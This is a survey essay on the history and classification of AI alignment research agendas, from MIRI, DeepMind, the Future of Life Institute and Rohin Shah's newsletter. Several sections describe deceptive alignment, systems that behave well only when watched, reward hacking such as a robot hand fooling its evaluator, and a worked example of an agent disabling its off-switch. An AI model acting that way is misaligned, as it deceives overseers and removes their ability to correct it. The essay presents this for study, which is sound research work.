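In decision theory, an agent is supposed to compare what would happen under each available action, but a deterministic program will only ever take one of them, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of oneself. With illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while a lone cooperator gets 0. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, so defecting always looks better (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But the copy will make the same move,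 so the only possible results are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which makes cooperating the better choice.

The right choice is less clear if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time. A satisfactory theory would have to specify which other computations change along with the agent's choice.

**Logical uncertainty.** Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is inside a box, but it assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the machine works also knows what it will do. Real reasoners often can't finish the calculation needed to predict its behavior. MIRI's best-known result on this problem is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

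**Vingean reflection.** An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check it by predicting everything it will do, because a successor that predictable would not be smarter. The agent therefore has to judge its successor's reasoning in general terms. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's must be too because it reasons the same way. In formal logic, this argument runs into the obstacle from Gödel's theorem that the 2015 research priorities also mention. Soares and Fallenstein had only partial solutions for toy models.

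"Agent Foundations" gives error tolerance and value specification a few pages each. The central puzzle in error tolerance is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The concern in value specification is what a system would learn from examples labelled good and bad. If the good examples all show happy people, the simplest lesson might be to build large numbers of smiling animatronic figures.

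### The machine-learning agenda

In its advance notice that May, MIRI (2016) said that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of the next year or more on the new problems. Taylor explained the three assumptions behind them in a talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The first two were that advanced AI would probably resemble more powerful versions of current machine-learning systems, and that it would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. The third was that it would be a good idea to build "task-directed" AI, which pursues a fairly concrete objective, such as curing cancer, with some human help in clarifying the goal and checking the plans.

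Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Taylor hoped task-directed AI would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could develop more ambitious systems under less time pressure. This is a fairly complete account of how the research could help, though the talk does not specify which task would make the world safe.

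Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working as systems became much more capable, so a method couldn't depend on a system failing to discover some fact or strategy. They had in mind guarantees such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period.

Three of their eight topics make a system safer by reducing its autonomy:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: the system notices when its training data doesn't settle a question, and asks a person.
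- Robust human imitation: the system does what a trusted person would have done, which gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI in return for milder failures.
- Informed oversight: the system helps its overseer to judge its actions accurately.

Ambiguity identification was the most developed of these. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable about an army neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones all under cloud, so the network had learned to detect brightness instead.

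A framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning would handle this by keeping every rule that fits the data so far. The system answers when the remaining rules all give the same answer, and otherwise outputs ⊥, which means "ask a human". "Tank type" and "brightness" give the same answer for every training picture but different answers for an American tank in sunshine, so the system asks, and the human's answer eliminates one of them. With N candidate rules and error-free answers, the system needs at most N − 1 questions.

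This approach works only if one of the rules is right. If they are all wrong in the same way, the system won't ask. Efficient methods also existed only for simple sets of rules, not for anything as complex as a large neural network.

Informed oversight is hard because being smarter than a system is not enough to supervise it. A program that writes stories might plagiarise, and copying a passage is easier than finding its source. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the works that a story borrows from. Nobody knew what form of report would also expose tricks that the designers hadn't thought of.

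The other five topics are for cases where human oversight isn't feasible:

- Generalizable environmental goals: the system pursues a result in the world and not just the appearance of one on its sensors.
- Conservative concepts: the system leaves strange borderline cases out of its categories. Asked for a screwdriver, it makes a fairly ordinary one instead of a tiny one that technically counts.
- Impact measures: the system pursues its goal with few side effects.
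- Mild optimization: the system stops when it has done the job well enough.
- Averting instrumental incentives: the system has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

MIRI uses a cooking robot to show how conservative concepts differ from ambiguity identification. The robot notices that the fridge is understocked, and there is a cat in the house. A robot that identifies ambiguity is unsure whether cats count as food and asks someone. A robot with conservative concepts assumes that cats are not food, since it is safer to leave out some foods than to include a pet.

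For environmental goals, Taylor and colleagues sketch a method using a robot that should put a sandwich in a room. A person first places a real sandwich there, which gives a goal state G. The system then scores any state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

where φ turns a detailed state into a short list of features. States that resemble G score close to zero, and others score lower. A photograph of a sandwich held in front of the camera looks right at that moment, but moving the camera would reveal the trick. If φ keeps the features that predict future observations, the photograph should therefore get a low score.

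This fails if the system plugs its sensors into a simulated world, where its future observations will also look right. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, its state still predicts an empty room, so its features can't jump to those of a room with a sandwich. They present this as an untested idea worth exploring.

Mild optimization is harder than it sounds. A designer could ask a system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, but the first plan it finds that qualifies might be to make as many as physically possible. Taylor proposed a "quantilizer" instead, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of some set of ordinary actions. Each action is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be under a random choice from the whole set, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as large. This limit is reassuring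 only if random actions from the set are very safe and the top 1% can still do the job. Taylor and colleagues say it is difficult to find a set with both properties.

### How the agendas fit together

For the agent foundations agenda, MIRI made no assumptions about when or how advanced AI would arrive. It hoped that a theory of reliable reasoning would give very strong guarantees about any such system, and chose the least understood problems because they seemed likely to need the most work. MIRI meant the machine-learning agenda to help most if advanced AI came relatively soon and developed fairly directly from existing methods. In both agendas, MIRI researchers mostly asked how they would achieve an outcome if they already had some powerful capability. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA*, staff described this approach as probably the main difference between their work and typical AI research.

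The launch post also matched the topics to those of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the table, "=" marks another name for the problem in the middle column, and "~" marks a similarity, sometimes a very rough one.

| Agent foundations | Machine-learning agenda | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliability** | | |
| ~ Realistic world-models (naturalized induction, ontology identification) | Generalizable environmental goals | ~ Avoiding reward hacking |
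| Decision theory | | |
| Logical uncertainty | | |
| Vingean reflection | | |
| **Error tolerance** | | |
| = Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | ~ Robustness to distributional change |
| | Robust human imitation | |
| | Informed oversight | ~ Scalable oversight |
| | Conservative concepts | |
| = Domesticity | Impact measures | ~ Avoiding negative side effects |
| | Mild optimization | |
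| | Averting instrumental incentives | |
| | | Safe exploration |

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. For example, the shutdown-button problem from 2014 is part of averting instrumental incentives. Some matches are also loose. Scalable oversight is about feedback that takes too much time or effort to give, while informed oversight is about systems that may deceive the person giving feedback, even if the feedback is easy to give.

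Neither of the two 2016 lists has an equivalent of decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection, although the 2015 research priorities included versions of all three.

### Four arguments for HRAD

The four arguments that Rice and Manheim found for this work are:

- Incidental utility: HRAD produces some knowledge that is useful for safety, whether or not it should be a priority. Wei Dai, for instance, argued that decision theory helps people to understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.
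- Deconfusion: researchers need clearer concepts of agency and reasoning before they have any hope of aligning advanced AI. Going ahead without them would be like planning a Moon landing before the invention of calculus.
- Precise specification: HRAD will produce a theory exact enough to build a trustworthy agent from the ground up. The MIRI researcher Abram Demski thought this possible, without necessarily working towards it.
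- Prediction: HRAD will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that nobody designed to be understandable.

The last two, precise specification and prediction, differ in how many systems the theory must cover. Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced AI system will act. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, and so for whichever one people end up building. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for prediction, though the alignment researcher John Wentworth had.

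Designing one safe system is easier than developing a theory that covers every system, but the design only helps if somebody builds it instead of a cheaper or more capable system. The general theory would help even if developers ignored MIRI's designs.

Each argument has critics. Some researchers reply to the deconfusion argument that machine learning experiments can also clear up confusion. Rohin Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough to support the several further layers of reasoning needed to guide the design of a real system. Dai stopped working on decision theory, partly out of concern that it could advance AI capabilities.

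Deconfusion seems to me​ant as a modest claim, but it is hard to test.

Researchers can feel less confused without being any closer to a safe system, so outsiders have to look for results that other people can use.

### Dewey's estimate and MIRI's reply

Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 research priorities, later led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had funded MIRI. In 2017 he published a critique of HRAD that included explicit probabilities. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would help.

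One of Dewey's doubts was whether the theory would apply to real systems, and he tentatively put the chance at 25%. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, was close in spirit to HRAD, but he knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone fix or design a working system. The theory might also take too many resources to apply, or use concepts that don't fit neural networks well.

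HRAD also had few supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and had consulted its own advisers. The responses were mostly unfavourable. Given both doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place.

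Dewey then lowered this to about 10%, because he put about 75% on other approaches being more promising. A system might instead learn to reason from human examples and feedback, and check with people when it was unsure. If that worked, HRAD would have little to add.

Even so, Dewey wanted funders to support some HRAD work, because few others would pay for it and a 10% chance of significant help was worth having. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose.

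Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI was a poor test, since it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He thought the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, because they had shaped how people design and evaluate real systems. He also said that HRAD topics were not each meant to prevent one particular disaster. A better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, should help with many failures, including deception and unstable goals. Soares didn't expect every serious flaw to cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team would more likely notice that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it.

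The precedents show that basic theory can pay off, but they are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. Dewey's first doubt has held up well, because the most capable systems built since then are large neural networks, the case in which Dewey expected HRAD to be least useful.

### The disagreement with Christiano

Much of the optimism about alternatives came from Christiano's work. Christiano and MIRI agreed that a highly intelligent system could have worthless goals, would tend to seek resources and deceive its operators, and would find ways around patches for individual failures. They disagreed about whether people could align a "messy" system produced by training or would need a "principled" one built on a theory of reasoning.

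MIRI's leading researchers thought that using a neural network for the confusing part of a problem doesn't resolve the confusion. A network that learns to guess mathematical facts must handle logical uncertainty somehow, but its designers still don't know how it does so. With an idealised algorithm, they could at least explain why the system does what it does.

Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. He also thought that safety researchers, as a small part of the AI field, could not expect to invent better methods than everyone else. So he argued that they should take whatever technique produced the most capable systems and look for an aligned version that was nearly as efficient. If they failed, they should look for a clear reason why it was impossible, which would help persuade developers to coordinate.

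Oversight could be practical under this plan because people would check only a sample of decisions. If an AI makes one decision per second, it makes 86,400 a day, and one person could spend the whole day checking just one of them. The person could also use other AI systems to help.

Christiano's plan has a demanding quantifier of its own, since it has to work for whichever technique wins. MIRI needed only one good design, but then needed developers to adopt it. I̵n

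 practice the two sides overlapped: Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with strongly influencing informed oversight and human imitation. But MIRI staff still expected that aligning even a machine-learning system would take deep new insights into intelligence.

### What happened to the agendas

In its August 2016 plan, MIRI (2016) assigned five researchers to the machine-learning agenda and expected "modest progress". The work fell short of that expectation. In a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor (2017) reported slow progress and said that the main line of work on ambiguity identification looked like a dead end.

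Taylor mostly blamed the way the problems had been chosen. They had seemed important and plausibly solvable, but nobody had a strong intuition about how to solve them, and it was often unclear what a solution would look like. The problem of environmental goals might have no recognisable mathematical statement. Logical uncertainty had been easier to work on because researchers had a better idea of what they wanted to prove.

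The equal split of time also never quite happened. Taylor officially led the agenda but mostly worked on other things, including logical induction, and admitted that this made the official story somewhat misleading. A survey that relied on MIRI's announcements would have overstated how much work the agenda received. Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers as a list of problems to think about.

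MIRI changed direction again soon afterwards. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimization, meant to produce systems that are transparent and easier to align than those trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. MIRI continued its agent foundations work alongside this search. It did not want to work on making current systems more robust, because it thought advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

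The update also makes deconfusion MIRI's official route to impact. MIRI would resolve enough basic confusion about alignment, then pass on what it learned to AI developers before they built a dangerous system. Soares, the main author, compares this to mathematicians learning to reason about infinity. Once a few people had worked out the right concepts, ordinary students could use them.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. It worried that insights into alignment could speed up AI capabilities, and found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider publication. It expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more trouble attracting staff and donors. Secrecy also made the deconfusion argument almost impossible for outsiders to check.

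The best evidence for that argument comes from work MIRI did publish. In a 2018 post, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper, "The Inner Alignment Problem", among its agent foundations work. It appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and the CoinRun experiment later showed a closely related failure in a trained agent. In this case, conceptual work helped people run better experiments.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that its private research push had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

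## Classifications from DeepMind and other institutions

By 2018 several institutions had published lists of alignment problems, and the same problem often had several names. MIRI's older agenda used "error tolerance" for an agent's willingness to let people correct it, other papers used "corrigibility", and DeepMind called a closely related problem "safe interruptibility". Some researchers therefore tried to sort the field into a few general categories.

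### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind's safety team started a research blog in September 2018. Its first post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, divides technical safety into three areas. Specification means defining what a system is for, robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. In the launch announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), the team says these areas cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum" to organise current and future work.

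*Concrete Problems* had grouped accidents by what went wrong in the design. Ortega, Maini and colleagues analyse such mistakes by distinguishing three versions of a system's goal:

- The ideal specification is what the designers really want, even if nobody can write it down in full.
- The design specification is what they actually build in, such as a reward function.
- The revealed specification is the goal that best describes what the system does. An observer has to infer it from behaviour.

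A specification problem is any mismatch between the ideal specification and the revealed one. The team calls it a design problem if the designers built in the wrong goal, and an emergent problem if the system departs from the goal they built in.

The post's examples include the CoastRunners boat and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small test environments by Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers. An agent in a gridworld learns from a reward function, but the researchers judge it by a separate performance function that it cannot observe. This hidden function represents the ideal specification.

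To illustrate robustness, the team describes a cleaning robot that has only worked in homes without pets. When it moves to an office with pets, it washes them with soap. In another example, changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier mistake a sloth for a race car with more than 99% confidence. Robustness also includes safe exploration. Researchers can work on preventing robustness failures or on helping systems recover from them.

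Assurance covers interpretability, as when a medical system explains its diagnosis so that doctors can check the reasoning. It also covers off-switches, where designers have to make sure that an agent has no reason to resist shutdown and that it doesn't learn the wrong thing about its task from being interrupted often.

The areas overlap, as the team acknowledges. Leike and colleagues had counted interruptibility as a specification problem only a year earlier.

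CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories as DeepMind. It deliberately leaves out operator training, which was part of what went wrong in the Uber crash. Casper and Mindermann classify research on building trustworthy systems using a similar sequence from safety engineering: specify and validate the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, then verify that it does.

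### The gaps between wishes and behaviour

The line between specification and robustness is often unclear. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) adapted the scheme to algorithms that keep inventing new things, as biological evolution does. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a robustness problem, because the drive stopped working well when the environment changed. By DeepMind's definitions it also looks like an emergent specification problem, and so does the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

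| Example | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Finish the race quickly | Score points | Score points |
| CoinRun agent | Get the coin | Get the coin | Go right |
| Human evolution | Produce a beneficial intelligence | Survive and reproduce | Follow human desires and values |

As a thought experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if it had an ideal objective. They argue that much of what we value, including art and justice, exists because people don't devote themselves to maximising reproduction, and that the departure from the design specification was therefore a good thing.

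If I, D and R are the ideal, design and revealed specifications, then I = R whenever I = D and D = R. But I = R could also hold because two mistakes cancelled out, so closing both gaps is sufficient but not strictly necessary for a system to do what people want. I don't think this should comfort a designer much, since nobody knows how to arrange for the mistakes to cancel.

### A map and a literature review

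The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) is far more detailed. Richard Mallah wrote it as input for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, drawing heavily on the 2015 research priorities, *Concrete Problems* and both MIRI agendas. It keeps the four headings of the 2015 priorities, renaming "validity" to "validation", and adds a fifth, "foundations". The headings go up to six levels deep, and Mallah cites more than 480 works.

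MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty has an obvious place in the foundations branch, which it lacks in DeepMind's three areas. Validation takes up more than half of the main text and includes reward hacking, side effects, learning human values and distributional shift, so a reader learns very little from the label "validation" alone. The cross-references are more useful. For example, Mallah's entry on logical uncertainty directs readers to work on how one program can safely control another.

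The Future of Life Institute also published the map in interactive form, as the *AI Safety Research Landscape*. Its related *Value Alignment Research Landscape* adds ethics and governance, on the grounds that beneficial AI also depends on the political context and rules around it.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, instead compared what different groups were already working on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They drew connections between nine agendas, three of which they inferred from recent papers by the groups concerned, and found seven clusters of problems. Value specification, reliability and corrigibility match the three challenges in MIRI's older agenda. The other four are:

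- Security: protecting a system against attackers.
- Safe learning: avoiding fatal mistakes during training.
- Intelligibility: making its decisions understandable.
- Societal consequences: dealing with legal, economic, political and military effects.

Only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to include the last one.

Everitt and colleagues also review proposed solutions, including three ways to make an agent corrigible, so that it doesn't resist shutdown. Designers can adjust its reward so that it is indifferent to being shut down, or build it to act as if shutdown will never happen. They can also make it uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a person's attempt to shut it down as evidence that stopping is better.

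An invented example shows how uncertainty helps. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone and the person stops only bad plans, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so it prefers to do that. But if the person presses the switch at random half the time, leaving it alone is worth only 2, and the agent does better by disabling it. Researchers disagreed about whether this last result was desirable.

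Everitt and colleagues also list five problems that had received less attention. One is that an AI might create subagents, which could keep running after people shut down the original. They warn that the biggest safety problem may be one that nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason not to treat the seven clusters as a ranking. The groups had also read and borrowed from each other, so a problem's appearance on several lists isn't independent evidence that it is important.

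### Krakovna's components and enablers

The DeepMind paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) examines the gap between ideal and design specifications in systems that only produce text. It argues that these systems can do harm by deceiving or manipulating people, whereas Amodei and colleagues had thought they had relatively little potential to cause harm. The paper also discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as if its goal were the training objective because doing so serves a different goal.

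Victoria Krakovna, also at DeepMind, included both developments in a 2022 overview, *Paradigms of AI alignment*. She divides research into components of an aligned system and enablers, which make the components easier to get right. *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023), a companion to the first shallow review, lists the overview among earlier attempts to enumerate the field.

The components are outer and inner alignment, which Krakovna defines using the three specifications from 2018. Outer alignment means the design specification matches the ideal one, and inner alignment means the revealed specification matches the design specification. The enablers are interpretability, foundations (such as the theory of agents that are part of their own environment), and understanding the bad incentives AI systems tend to have.

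Robustness no longer has a separate heading. Krakovna puts it in the same gap as inner alignment, but expects ordinary robustness problems to matter less as systems improve. For example, a more capable cleaning robot would probably know what a pet is, but it could still have the wrong goal, and its abilities would then make it more dangerous.

Assurance also disappeared as a category. Interpretability became an enabler, and resistance to shutdown one of the bad incentives. Learning a reward from people doesn't remove such incentives. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but instead hovered between the ball and the camera, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded.

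| Problem | DeepMind's 2018 post | Future of Life Institute | Everitt and colleagues | Krakovna, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Specification | Validation | Value specification | Bad incentives |
| Unsafe exploration | Robustness | Validation | Safe learning | No entry |
| Interpretability | Assurance | Control | Intelligibility | Enabler |
| Resistance to shutdown | Assurance | Control | Corrigibility | Bad incentives |

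The labels kept changing, and in the abstract of a later talk at the University of Maryland, Krakovna gave "reward design and generalization" as examples of components. "Generalization" is easier to apply than "inner alignment" because researchers can study how a system generalises without first deciding whether it has a goal.

### A system that behaves well only when tested

A system that does what people want during tests and something else afterwards is hard to place in any of these schemes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simple version called the absent supervisor. The agent loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. It can therefore learn to take the long way when watched and the shortcut otherwise. Leike and colleagues called this a specification problem, since the reward function gives more reward for the shortcut when the supervisor is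 absent.

A deceptively aligned model could behave in exactly the same way even with a correct reward function. It would have learned some other goal, and would behave well in tests so that people don't correct it. In the gridworld, the designer can fix the problem by penalising the shortcut at all times, but the deceptive model's penalty is already right, so somebody has to find out what goal the model is pursuing.

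DeepMind's 2018 scheme classifies the gridworld case as a design problem and the deceptive model as an emergent one. Both could also fit under robustness, because conditions change between testing and use, and under assurance, because monitoring is supposed to catch them.

Mallah's map spreads the absent supervisor problem over three branches. Validation includes the warning that flaws in an advanced agent may not show until it has been in use for a while. Security includes trip wires and confined test environments, and control includes the oversight of systems that might manipulate their supervisors. Everitt and colleagues list the problem among DeepMind's in their diagram, but don't mention it under any of their seven clusters. Value specification and intelligibility seem to be the clusters closest to it.

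Krakovna gives the clearest classification of the deceptive model, placing it under inner alignment. Possible remedies include interpretability and debate, where a second AI has an incentive to point out the deception. The gridworld agent, however, has an outer alignment problem. To use the scheme, a researcher must already know why the system misbehaves. Test results alone can't show this, because the revealed specification appears to match the ideal one in both cases during the tests.

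### Implicit routes to impact

None of these classifications fully explains how solving a problem would reduce risk. Ortega, Maini and colleagues come closest when they compare AI with early programming languages. Tony Hoare called the null pointer, a feature he had introduced, his "billion-dollar mistake", and such features are very hard to remove once much software depends on them. On this view, safety researchers should influence the basic design of AI systems before bad choices become permanent. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't explain why developers would accept a safer design that cost more.

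In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, compared robustness research to making sure that a bridge stays up, which is central to the work of everyone designing it. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of Rohin Shah's newsletter, summarises the reasoning: an unsafe system won't do what its builders want, so they have no reason to use it.

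This works well for a robot that washes pets, since customers would complain, but badly for a system that behaves well only when tested, which looks like a good product until after release. It also assumes that failures harm the builders, when they often harm other people instead.

Mallah recommends a portfolio of approaches because research teams make very different assumptions about future AI. Everitt and colleagues compare their field to making buildings safe against earthquakes, and add that safety solutions often have near-term benefits. These are reasons to fund research, but they don't show how the results would reach developers. Krakovna's scheme includes more of the steps from research to an aligned system, with enablers helping with components and the components producing the system, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would build that system.

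Shah, a member of DeepMind's safety team, corrected the 2022 overview's description of the team's work. The team later explained its reasoning more fully in its 2025 plan, which states five assumptions explicitly. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to that plan for the team's overall vision. They also report that the team now concentrates more on "landing things in production", the step that the 2018 classification left out.

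## The Alignment Newsletter and yearly reviews

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, started the *Alignment Newsletter* to tell researchers which new work to read. The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient on 9 April 2018, and 172 more issues followed.

The newsletter was meant to be weekly, though Shah switched to every two weeks in the summer of 2019. Regular publication ended with issue 171. Shah titled issue 172 "Sorry for the long hiatus!" The last issue, number 173, came out on 21 July 2022 in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version read by Robert Miles.

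### Format and readers

Each issue opened with a few highlights. Shah sorted the other items under headings such as "technical AI alignment" and "news", with subheadings like "forecasting" and "handling groups of agents". Entries named the summariser and explained what the work's authors had done or argued. The summariser's opinion, if any, went in a separate paragraph with a label such as "Rohin's opinion".

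In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019), Shah called these opinions probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they already think are important, so they tend to be too positive about them. A researcher who didn't do the work can help readers correct for this. However, one regular reader pointed out that Shah avoided strongly negative opinions.

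Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah suggested that readers think of it as the main product and the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. The spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018, and it often lacked good work on agent foundations because Shah found that work hard to understand. Using it to measure MIRI's share of the field would therefore have produced an underestimate.

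Shah published readership figures after one year and again in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021):

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |

The number of people opening an issue of the newsletter roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. By May 2022 there were over 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. In 2019 Shah thought that only 100 to 200 of the subscribers could be safety and policy researchers. He looked up 25 at random to find out who the rest were. Six were researchers with no obvious interest in existential risk, and he couldn't find five others.

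Each issue of the newsletter took Shah about 15 hours. He spent 700 to 800 hours on it in the first year, but would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and a separate publisher. By 2021 most of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah was again producing most of the content.

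### ARCHES in the newsletter

Issue 103, in 2020, led with *ARCHES*, the report by Critch and Krueger. Shah summarised the introduction and how the report sorts risks, but left out its 29 research directions because they would have made the entry too long.

Shah returned to *ARCHES* in issue 118, which includes a podcast interview with Critch and clearly separates summary from opinion. In the summary, Critch argues for working on situations with many AI systems and many people. Companies have strong reasons to make one system serve one user well, so that problem will get attention. When harm comes from many parties interacting, there is often nobody to blame, so preventing it is nobody's job. The example is a huge medical bill that arrives because someone failed to send a form.

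Shah gives his own view only in the opinion, which is about as long as the argument it responds to. He had estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what their users want, assuming no extra effort from people who prioritise the long-term future. He gave Critch's risks a similar weight, but not a much greater one, because governments and regulators already deal with problems of that kind. Far fewer people worked on Critch's areas, perhaps 10 to 100 times fewer within the effective altruism movement, but Shah thought the same amount of work would achieve more on the narrower technical problem. He was unsure which to recommend to someone with technical skills.

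Krueger then commented that he disagreed with Critch and did not expect economic incentives to solve the one-system, one-user problem well enough or soon enough. Someone who had read only the summary could easily have assumed that both authors held Critch's view.

### From separate items to an account of the field

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in early 2020, covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018. He had about 500 articles to choose from and linked to more than 300. The review has a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300.

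The main headings are basic analysis of AI risk, agency and optimization, value learning, robustness, scaling to superhuman abilities, universality, interpretability, impact regularization, causal modeling, oracles, decision theory, forecasting, AI progress, and field building. Shah thought of the articles as points in a network and ordered them to show the links between them, not to rank them.

The middle of the review begins with robustness. Shah argues that nobody can expect a system to withstand every possible mistake, since people can't either. A more realistic aim is a system that always tries to do what people want, or at least always tries to keep them in control. Developers could train a second system to search for situations where the first one doesn't do this, then train the first to correct those failures.

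But the searching system should be more capable than the one it tests, so people need a way to supervise systems that outperform them. One proposal is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Developers then train a new system to produce the combined answer quickly, and repeat the process with that system. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

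Both methods try to approximate the answer that an enormous tree of people would reach if each person worked on a small piece of the question. For example, splitting every question into 10, six times over, produces a million small questions at the bottom of the tree. The factored cognition hypothesis is that such a tree can do any task we care about. Many researchers doubt it, because some thinking seems to need a lot of context or sudden insight.

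The next link is universality, which means that the tree knows everything the supervised system knows. A supervisor with this property would recognise that the story in MIRI's informed oversight problem was plagiarised. Universality is also close to interpretability, the next heading.

These steps make a fairly good route from research to a safer system, but Shah partly inferred that route from articles by different people, most of whom were working on only one step.

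Shah's review is much weaker outside his own interests. He says he barely touched on interpretability and adversarial examples because he had not been following those fields, and the short version covers a year of decision theory in one sentence. He also mostly left out papers whose main result was a better score, because there was little else to say about them. The space a topic gets is therefore a poor guide to how much work people did on it.

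By default, Shah tried to describe each argument in the long version in a way its author would accept, and he put his own additions in italics. He left out the names of authors and organisations so that readers would judge the ideas without relying on trust in whoever proposed them. This seems sensible for a review of arguments, but donors and job-seekers could not use the text to see who was doing what. Shah used much of the same material in a 2020 conference talk.

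### The two podcasts

The Future of Life Institute had already recorded a two-part survey of that kind with Shah in 2019. In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, he goes through the technical research organisations one at a time and compares their research philosophies. The second part covers particular approaches in more depth.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, released in April 2020, host Lucas Perry discussed the review with Shah and Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. Shlegeris added a lot by objecting to points that Shah's written summaries had covered only briefly.

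They agreed that one well-known argument for AI risk fails. The argument is that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score for how good each outcome is, and that such an agent will therefore seek power. Shah's counterexample is a robot that only twitches. Some utility function scores exactly that series of twitches highest, so the robot maximises that function perfectly without seeking power. Shah admitted he had believed the argument for half a year. Both still found its conclusion plausible for other reasons, such as that useful systems will probably need goals.

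Their estimates differed most on the overall danger:

| | Shah | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that AI progress is gradual | 95% if human-level AI comes within about 20 years, lower if later | about 70% |
| Chance of good, cheap alignment methods in time | slightly below 30% | about 30% |
| Middle estimate for human-level AI | about 2050 | about 2040 |

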